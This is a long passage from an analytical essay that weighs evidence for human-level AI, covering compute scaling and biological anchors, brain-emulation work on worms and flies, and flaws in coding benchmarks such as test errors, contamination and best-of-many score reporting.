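Recent hardware growth is a different kind of evidence, because AI companies pay for much of it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Investors probably wouldn't have paid for this if the models had stopped improving, so the spending is more probable if human-level AI is feasible. But it is more probable because the models work, so someone who has already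 counted the models' success as evidence shouldn't count the spending again.

### Performance and compute

Defenders of the hardware argument reply that the blog post is too harsh. One commenter on the post argued that if computers had stayed at the level of the 1970s, the best algorithms for human-level AI might have been too demanding for anyone even to experiment with. The commenter added that performance on many problems scales with hardware, and that the brain, the only known example of human-level intelligence, needs a lot of it.

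In his 1998 paper, Moravec goes further and argues that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. He thought AI made little progress for thirty years because a typical AI workstation in 1990 ran at about a million instructions per second, as fast as the supercomputers AI's pioneers had used in 1960. This evidence is hard to interpret. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, governments could have sped up AI by giving a few researchers supercomputers. If it depends on the fastest available computer, the speed of a typical workstation doesn't matter.

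Better evidence comes from models that differ only in compute, the field's word for computing power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of language models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The models within a family share the same algorithms and data, so differences in training compute, the number of operations that go into training a model, should explain most of the differences in capability. They fitted the equation

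C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. The average value of k was 0.168, using natural logarithms, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 on the scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At this rate, making up the difference with compute alone would take about 500 times as much of it.

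Scaling results provide evidence about feasibility that hardware growth alone does not. If some barrier made human-level AI infeasible, performance might well have leveled off as researchers added compute, and over the range they have tried, it mostly hasn't. This favors feasibility only moderately, because a barrier could still lie beyond that range and because performance here means success on benchmarks. The results also support a limited form of K, that more hardware improves the performance of existing software, but they don't show that more hardware produces new software.

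### Would the trend have held in another history?

Eder's calculation also requires the doubling to continue. Moore's law extrapolates a curve without a theory of its causes, which makes its assumptions hard to examine. Armstrong and colleagues propose testing patterns like this with a "counterfactual resiliency check", which involves imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have held.

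They first apply it to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which humanity has gone through a series of transformations in brain size, hunting, agriculture and industry. The model uses the timing of these transformations to predict the date and speed of the next, an AI revolution. Small changes to history seem to break the pattern. Climate or geography could have confined early humans to a few regions and changed the dates of hunting and farming. The ancient Greeks could plausibly have started an industrial revolution, though probably a slower one, and industrialization might have started later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves. Anyone who trusts the model has to explain why such changes would not have mattered.

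Moore's law does better on this check. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to think of anything that would reliably break it as long as technological civilization survived. Customers in almost any such history would want faster chips, and the trend doesn't depend on any single invention or coal field. One could argue that the law needs a free market, in which case the check has uncovered a hidden assumption.

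A trend that passes the check can still end, because the check varies only history, and the limits of physics are the same in every history. By 2021 Jacob Cannell, another commenter under Yudkowsky's post, thought Moore's law was petering out as chips approached those limits. The check also doesn't support the inference from progress in chips to progress in AI. Graphics processors, which engineers developed largely for video games, contributed much to modern neural networks. Without video games, the world might have had just as many transistors but much slower progress in AI.

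### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, developed the hardware argument most fully in a 2020 report. Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI need not match people at every cognitive task.

Moravec and Eder compared the brain with the computer that would run the finished program. Cotra instead estimated the compute needed to train the program, because modern AI systems learn from data and training takes far more computation than running. The calculation starts with a program that needs about 10¹⁶ operations per second to run. This is ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, to allow for human engineers being less efficient than evolution.

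Cotra then estimated the training compute in several ways, each anchored to a biological quantity. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared, about 10⁴¹ operations.

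Most of the weight goes to anchors between these two, which assume a neural network about as large as the brain and estimate how much data it would need with the training methods of 2020. The answer depends on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. Each example takes little computation if feedback comes after a second, but months of computation if it comes after months. Another anchor uses a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The wiki page *Hans Moravec* quotes a summary that puts the training of Cotra's program at roughly 10³³ operations, as much computation as running the finished program for three billion years.

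Cotra gave each anchor a probability, which produced a distribution over the computation needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra then converted this into dates by projecting how fast better algorithms would lower the requirement, chips would get cheaper, and companies would spend more on their largest training runs. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the probability that the largest affordable training run exceeds that year's requirement.

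In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) calls this way of forecasting "the trick that never works". His main objection, according to the wiki page's summary, is that the same reasoning would fail for energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone can see that computers use energy differently from bodies. Yudkowsky expects computers to use computation just as differently from brains, and thinks comparing the two by computation looks more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute.

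The objection is strong against using any single anchor as a best guess, but weaker against using the anchors as upper limits. In the comments, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy argued that if evolution found the best algorithm, people will match the brain when they have as much compute, or sooner if it found a worse one. Kosoy noted that this assumes evolution couldn't find algorithms that are out of people's reach. Even with that assumption, the limit is very loose, because the evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor, a difference of 113 years if compute doubles every two years.

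The researcher Carl Shulman also replied, arguing that forecasts should put compute first because it has changed the most. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labor going into AI had grown by only a few. Mark Xu added that each algorithm improves with compute up to some point and then hardly at all. New algorithms mostly push this point higher, he argued, so progress can follow compute quite smoothly even though the algorithms keep changing. Kosoy was not convinced, and asked whether any amount of compute would let chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements into questions, compete with GPT-3.

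Paul Christiano reported chess tests that bear on this disagreement. They compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern program. A team could have won in 1995 on about 50 times less compute by using modern algorithms, or for far less than a thousandth of the cost by using modern hardware. By that measure, hardware mattered several times more. But software looks far more important if the goal is the 2015 standard of play, because Fritz could hardly have reached it on any amount of hardware. How much of the progress in chess came from hardware therefore depends on the level of play one picks.

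### Compute against algorithms

Researchers now measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a program that drew attention in 2012 for how well it recognized objects in photographs. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that estimates by this method can differ about tenfold, depending on whether one picks an easy or a difficult level to match.

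For recent models, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The most capable models gained 0.55 units a year on their scale, and better algorithms alone would have given about 0.3 of this. The yearly factor is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 1 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60, though a commenter on that post objected that the result comes mainly from a few models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms.

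These rates change Eder's calculation. Suppose that, with today's algorithms, human-level AI would need computers a million times more powerful than today's. If computers double in power every two years and algorithms stay the same, closing that gap takes 40 years. If better algorithms also cut the requirement sixfold each year, it takes six and a half years, and if they cut it fiftyfold, a little over three. Knowing the hardware trend exactly would therefore still leave a range of about 3 to 40 years, depending on how fast algorithms improve.

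Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 point the same way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives data on how the company's models had improved in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that this figure includes the later stages of training, but a commenter there notes that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

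A run of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times Cotra's lifetime anchor and a ten-millionth of the 10³³ in the summary of Cotra's report. But Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for six years, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 are equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ in 2020. With yearly factors from 1 to 50, the equivalent ranges from 10²⁶ to 10³⁶. Knowing exactly how much compute went into a model is therefore not enough to tell whether it has passed 10³³ or is still far below it.

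Pretraining data have a similar weakness. Radar Digital reports that the successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers.

Compute still matters, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, pointed out that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better software. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this into a model. They note that compute and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete have both grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, slower growth in compute would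 slow the growth in task length proportionally.

Some algorithms also show their advantage only at scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows as developers add compute. A researcher with 1990s hardware could have designed one and seen little reason to prefer it.

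This is the strongest argument for Moravec's premise that software keeps pace with hardware, because it supplies a mechanism. It also shifts attention from the largest training run to the compute a company has for research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵. Labor includes work done by AI, and compute includes only what is used for experiments. In this model, a company that doubled its compute for experiments while keeping its labor constant would improve its software 37% faster, even if it never trained a larger model.

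## Weighing progress in brain scanning

A computer fast enough to match a brain still needs a program, and one proposal is to copy that program from a brain. The brain is a physical system that produces intelligence, so if people scanned one in enough detail and a computer reproduced how its parts affect each other, the computer should behave as the original did, without anyone needing to discover how intelligence works.

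Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned this idea into a research plan after a workshop in Oxford. By emulation they mean something stricter than simulation. Describe a brain by its state x, a rule f for how the state changes in response to inputs I, and a rule g for the outputs it produces:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

output(t) = g(x(t))

A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever rules it uses. It emulates the brain if its own states also change according to f, so that it behaves the same way for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would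 either have the memory or report that it didn't.

### A plan that could fail early

Most claims about human-level AI could not be tested by experiment, but Armstrong and colleagues named brain emulation as an exception because it makes testable predictions about the near and medium term. Sandberg and Bostrom had designed their plan to be testable, following Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who proposes an untried technology must list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them.

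"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" assumes, among other things, that a computer can calculate everything in the brain that affects behavior, that researchers can understand the brain's parts well enough to model them, and that a practical computer can run the result. The key assumption is scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, finer events don't matter to the behavior of the whole. Computers have this property, so a program can mimic an old computer by tracking its bits without modeling the currents in its wires. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict the large swirls without also calculating the small ones.

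Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. If it has one, emulators can ignore most of the 10²⁶ particles that Landgrebe and Smith said nobody could ever measure. Most people at the workshop guessed that a model would have to track the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the electrical and chemical state inside each one. They thought this would require images with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers.

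The plan also sets milestones, starting with a worm and moving on to an insect or snail that can learn, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. A false assumption could therefore show up long before anyone tried to emulate a human brain. Armstrong and colleagues added that emulation was one of the few proposals with a convincing case that sustained work would be enough, without new insights.

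### Recording, mapping and running

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record the activity of neurons in a living animal, map the connections between neurons in dead tissue, and combine both in a computer model. A complete map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. The table gives the state of recording and mapping in 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Best recording of single neurons | Wiring map |
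|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about half of all neurons | complete, about ten datasets |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | about 80% of the brain | whole brain imaged, tracing under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | tens of thousands of neurons | complete for adults |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 1 million neurons | a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | tiny samples from patients | about a cubic millimeter, 0.00007% of the brain |

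No experiment has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Researchers usually make active neurons glow under a microscope and take between 1 and 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to catch the individual signals of many neurons. Recordings last minutes or hours and collect about a hundred times as much data per second as they did in 2008. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep researchers from recording whole mammal brains this way for the foreseeable future.

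Mapping avoids those limits because it is done on dead tissue, which doesn't move. Researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this process cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, in 2025 dollars, and about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects.

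At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. At $1 it would cost $86 billion, roughly what Anthropic would spend on computing in two years at its late-2026 rate. The price per neuron fell 165-fold in about four decades, halving roughly every five years. At that pace, reaching $1 would take about 35 more years.

Schons is more hopeful in *Building Brains on a Computer*. In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost more than $7 billion, nearly all of it to pay people to correct the tracing. Schons thinks that new ways of enlarging and coloring the tissue, together with software that does most of the correcting, could make it possible for $100 million in about five years, or about $1.40 per neuron. But prices per neuron from small animals understate the cost for large ones, which have more tissue to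 image per neuron. The volumes given by Zanichelli and colleagues imply that a human brain has roughly 15 to 20 times as much tissue per neuron as a zebrafish larva's.

Running a brain model at human scale has turned out to be easier than making it accurate. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. According to Schons, the team simplified the model by guessing the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and by giving each neuron about 600 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Real neurons have five to ten times as many. Almost any network of that size would have run equally well, so the result is almost entirely evidence about computers rather than brains.

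A much smaller model, also from 2024, is better evidence. A group at UC Berkeley built it from the actual wiring of the fruit fly's brain, sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, and let the activity spread. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, although most of the model's neurons were silent during the test.

### Forty years with the worm's map

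Falling prices for brain maps count as progress toward emulation only under a background assumption K, that researchers can work out what a brain does from a map of its wiring. If K is false, researchers might be unable to emulate a brain even if maps were free.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimeter long, is the obvious test. Its 302 neurons are arranged much the same way in every animal. White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work, during which they traced neurons across printed photographs with colored pens. Computing power has not been the obstacle since then, because a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons.

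OpenWorm, the best-known attempt to build a working model of a worm, started in 2011 and can produce basic crawling. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go from the neurons to the body but not back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds the return path. Its 136 model neurons respond to a simulated environment, and its body moves in a realistic zigzag as it follows a chemical. The team checked the model neurons against electrical measurements from only five real neurons, and set the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. Neither model learns which smells go with food, seeks out a preferred temperature or sleeps, as a living worm does.

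One reason is that the wiring leaves out much of the signaling. Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one kind of these chemicals, and no model of the worm includes them. Also, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can vary between two worms of the same age and sex, and the 1986 map combined parts of several animals.

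Researchers can also ignore the wiring and train an artificial network only on recordings of neural activity. Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated, from the rate at which more data improved the predictions, that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

All this is strong evidence against K. Suppose someone in 1986 gave K a 50% probability. The chance that nobody would have a faithful model of a 302-neuron animal four decades later might be 10% if a map were enough and 95% if it weren't. By Bayes' formula, the probability of K then falls to just under 10%.

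Defenders of emulation have two replies. The first is that few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, which is a fair reason to raise the 10% somewhat. The second, from Schons, is that the worm is unusually hard to record, because its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second and its body twists into shapes that no current software can follow. But if a map were enough, nobody would need the recordings, so this reply supports only a weaker assumption, that a map would be enough in combination with recordings and chemical data. Sandberg and Bostrom never assumed more than that. They pointed out in 2008 that the worm's wiring was known but its electrical measurements were still missing. Nobody has tested the weaker assumption yet, because nobody has collected all those data from any animal.

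### The fly that Eon announced

In early March 2026 a cofounder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a simulated fruit fly. The fly walked toward slices of banana, stopped to clean itself when dust built up, and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual body. Millions of people saw the posts, and many concluded that somebody had uploaded a fly.

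Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published a few days later, is more modest. The team had combined parts that other researchers had already published. The brain was the Berkeley model, in which each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The body had 87 joints and moved in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed touch and taste signals from the body to the matching sensory neurons. It also converted the activity of a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 command neurons, which carry signals out of the brain, into instructions to turn, speed up, groom or eat. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons would affect the body.

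The main brain model produced neither of the two most impressive things in the video, the lifelike leg movements and the glowing neurons. It controlled where the body went, but separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The glowing neural activity shown beside the fly came from a second model, of the fly's visual system, as researchers who work on brain emulation point out in Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. This visual model also fed signals into the brain model, but Eon Systems calls these "decorative" because they had little influence on what the fly did.

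The Carboncopies Foundation argues that a body that can already walk can turn almost any input, even the output of a random number generator, into something that looks like fly behavior. A virtual fly can even walk without a brain map. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network trained on the recorded movements of real flies.

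### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted a more vivid demonstration, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to the body of a fly and got it to walk. They had begun the project the previous December, knowing that several groups had similar ones.

Their model works as a loop. The fly body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how fast these are changing. The team mixed these readings at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or smell. The activity then spread through a model of all 302 neurons. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the chemical a neuron releases determined whether it excited or inhibited its neighbors.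 The team did not train any part of the loop up to this point.

They did train the last part, a decoder. This artificial network compresses the activity of the worm's motor neurons to 16 numbers and converts those into forces for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs. They trained it by reinforcement learning to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies.

The resulting model walked with lifelike joint angles and leg coordination, even though worms have no legs and a worm has fewer neurons in its whole body than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. Brunton and colleagues call their model scientifically meaningless. They think the worm's wiring only supplied a rich mixture of changing signals, which a randomly connected network could have done equally well, and that all the learning took place in the decoder.

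Let H be the hypothesis that a model faithfully emulates a fly's brain, and E the observation that its body walks like a fly. P(E | H) might be 0.95. Before the experiment, someone might have thought that a model with the wrong brain would rarely walk well, and put P(E | not-H) at 0.1. Seeing the fly walk would then raise a prior of 5% for H to 33%. After the experiment, 0.9 is a more reasonable value for P(E | not-H) when developers have trained the movements, and the same observation raises the 5% prior only to 5.3%.

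The worm experiment differs from Eon's. Eon had not released its code, so the team had to choose their own task and training method. Eon's brain model also came from the right animal, and its taste signals went to taste neurons. The worm experiment therefore greatly weakens walking as evidence but does not weaken the Berkeley group's result about sugar. The group predicted which neurons would respond, and that prediction could easily have been wrong. The result supports a narrower claim, that wiring explains much of what happens in some of the fly's circuits.

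Reviewers for the journal eLife agreed with the paper's main point but questioned some of the reasoning. Worms crawl in a rhythmic wave and flies walk in a rhythmic gait, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. If so, the model is not quite meaningless, and the trick might fail for behavior without a rhythm, such as navigating by sight. One reviewer asked how the team would have discovered that the model was useless if they hadn't known from the start.

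In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley proposes a control experiment in which anyone who gets lifelike behavior from a connectome checks whether a randomly connected one produces it too. His colleague Srinivas Turaga suspects that any random network might walk if attached to the body as Eon's was. The eLife reviewers asked Brunton and colleagues to run this control with random or shuffled wiring, because the team had only asserted what it would show. The control measures the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which people otherwise have to guess. If nine random networks out of ten walk as well as the real one, the walking provides almost no evidence about the wiring.

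Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely concedes the point. He told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Shiu also co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, which discloses that he owns a stake in Eon.

### Tests that a wrong brain would fail

A better test checks for something that a wrong model would be unlikely to get right by luck or training. The Carboncopies Foundation wants to compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's, both during a task and at rest. For example, flies keep track of their heading with an internal compass, and an emulation should have one that behaves the same way.

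Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested another test in 2008: train an animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation remembers. Researchers could train ten flies, each to avoid one of two odors chosen by coin toss. The probability that all ten emulations would avoid the right odor by luck is 1 in 1,024. The developers couldn't produce that result by training the body either, provided they didn't know which odor each fly had learned to avoid. Success would be strong evidence that the scan had captured those memories. It would also support scale separation, at least for flies, since the model would have worked without tracking every molecule.

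A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so even that would leave a long way to go. But each success would raise the probability that people can build human-level AI by this route, and therefore that they can build it at all.

Slow progress is much weaker evidence in the other direction, because people can build AI without copying a brain. Suppose someone gives emulation a 30% chance of ever working and all other routes together a 60% chance, and treats the two as independent. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 72%. If disappointing results with worms and flies halved the chance for emulation, the total would fall to 66%. Proof that emulation could never work would lower the total only to 60%.

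This calculation depends on why emulation fails. If researchers can't collect enough data about neuropeptides, other routes to human-level AI are no less likely to work. But if they found that intelligence depends on something the brain does that no computer can calculate, every other route would be in doubt too. So far the evidence points to the first kind of failure, since the gaps that Zanichelli and colleagues list for the worm are missing measurements, inadequate instruments and poor coordination between laboratories.

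## Weighing benchmark successes

Hardware and brain scans are evidence about what people might use to build a thinking machine. Tests look like more direct evidence, because a machine that passes one has already done some of the work people associate with thinking. For decades the favorite test was chess. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. Good human players plan, weigh risks and learn from their mistakes, and many people assumed that a machine would need the same abilities to play well and could then use them for other tasks.

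Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without any such general abilities. It could not play checkers or read a newspaper. The win refuted the background assumption K that only a generally intelligent machine could play championship chess. Without K, the win was little evidence for human-level AI.

### First steps and moving goals

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been warning against this kind of inference since the 1960s. He later called it the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. An early success need not be a step toward the goal. Dreyfus compared AI's early successes to climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber gets closer, but no tree is tall enough, and climbing doesn't help anyone build a rocket.

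The order in which machines gained abilities supports his point. Karnofsky notes in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that computers were superhuman at chess long before they could reliably tell photos of dogs from photos of cats, which was still the subject of a public competition in 2013. Forecasting would be easy if AI systems passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to Nobel-worthy research, but Karnofsky knows of no scale of AI progress that experts wouldn't fiercely dispute. Armstrong and colleagues consider Dreyfus's criticism of AI very prescient, and think it could have improved the field if it had been less antagonistic.

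AI researchers commonly complain that such critics say a task takes real intelligence until a machine does it, and then say it was only calculation.

Changing one's mind in this way can be legitimate. Hofstadter believed that chess required thought until he saw how a machine played it, and seeing how a machine performs a task is a good way to find out that K is false.

The complaint is stronger against people who change their minds every time. Suppose a critic gives each of five tests an 80% chance of requiring general intelligence, and narrow programs pass all five. If the 80% were accurate and the tests independent, this would happen about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). The critic is evidently bad at judging which tests require general intelligence, so their opinion of a sixth deserves little trust. The same is true of an enthusiast who also said 80% and announced a breakthrough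 after each success.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Benchmarks have largely replaced matches against champions, and they need their own K. A high score is evidence of an ability if the developers didn't train the model on the answers, the scoring separates right answers from wrong ones, the tasks represent the wider ability, and nobody picked the result from many tries. OpenAI has documented in detail how some of these assumptions can fail in software engineering.

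SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of 2,294 problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. Many of these tests turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon reported scores on it whenever they released a new model.

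By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

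Most of the flaws were in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original repair that a correct repair could lack. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name the report didn't mention, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the report. One report described a single bug, but the programmer had fixed three at once and the tests covered all three.

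If nobody could pass the 82 flawed problems fairly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6% on the whole benchmark. The slowdown near 80% was therefore weak evidence that the models had stopped improving.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the report didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. This is a sign of contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data.

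To check how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over 15 turns, to try to get them to reveal what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some problems. For one problem, Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the problem's ID.

Faulty tests made models look worse at programming than they were, while contamination made them look better. The 82 flawed problems account for 16.4 percentage points and the 31 suspicious successes for 6.2, but subtracting one from the other would not give the net error, because some faulty tests may have been passable by luck and contamination may also have helped with sound problems. The real ability of the best models could have been above or below 80%.

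Problems that a model often fails are a good place to look for tests that reject correct work. The audit was less suited to finding tests that accept bad work, because these are more likely to be among the problems that models pass, most of which it left out.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since contamination can make rival models look better than they are. But OpenAI's own model was one of the three that had memorized answers, and the company published examples that anyone can compare with the original fixes.

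### Replacing a flawed benchmark

OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and AI agents under human supervision flagged 27.4%. Again, some tests were too strict, but others were so lax that incomplete repairs passed.

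If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. The best models scored 80.3%, so at least ten points would have come from broken tasks. The models may have passed those tasks because the tests were lax, or because they guessed or remembered what the tests required.

Errors in a benchmark's answers can have the same effect as overly strict tests. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the improvement in measured ability as significant. The old version was therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring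 their ability.

Landgrebe and Smith use the first SWE-bench audit in their case against human-level AI. They also note that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They allow that part of the difference comes from harder tasks, but call the contrast striking and blame the models' inability to cope with novel situations. The best score on the public tasks reached 80.3% within eight months, so 23% was not a limit, though some of the rise may come from contamination or lax tests.

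They concede that flawed benchmarks are no evidence that human-level AI is impossible. Bayes' formula gives the same answer. People write faulty tests and post solutions online whether or not human-level AI is feasible, so finding such flaws has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Their more modest conclusion is that the audits substantially weaken the empirical case for general intelligence in machines. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relied on a single score. But they also write that SWE-bench Verified "overstated capability", and OpenAI's audit doesn't establish that, because most of the flaws the engineers counted made scores too low.

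Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case when they say that contamination is hard to rule out. They cite a review of 55 studies, which found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination. Developers can avoid the problem by testing models on questions written after training ended or on unpublished questions.

### The best of many tries

Even when a test is sound and uncontaminated, a developer can also get a flattering score by trying many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith cite Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many versions there and published only the best result.

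Suppose a company has ten versions of a model that would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 500 questions, luck typically moves a version's score by about two points in either direction. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the ten will score about 73% on average. Someone who sees only this score will think the model is about three points better than it is.

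People who build automated trading systems know this problem well. Saks (2026) recalls in *The Validation Crisis* developing six or seven trading strategies that earned spectacular returns on past prices and collapsed under proper testing. In both fields, the remedy is for the developer to pick one version, run it once on new data, and report how many versions there were. In the example, the chosen model would fall back to about 70% on new questions.

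### Easy questions, many times

Most benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models succeed every time. They wrote 136 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming, and added three variants of each. Then they ran 18 models on each of the 544 prompts six times.

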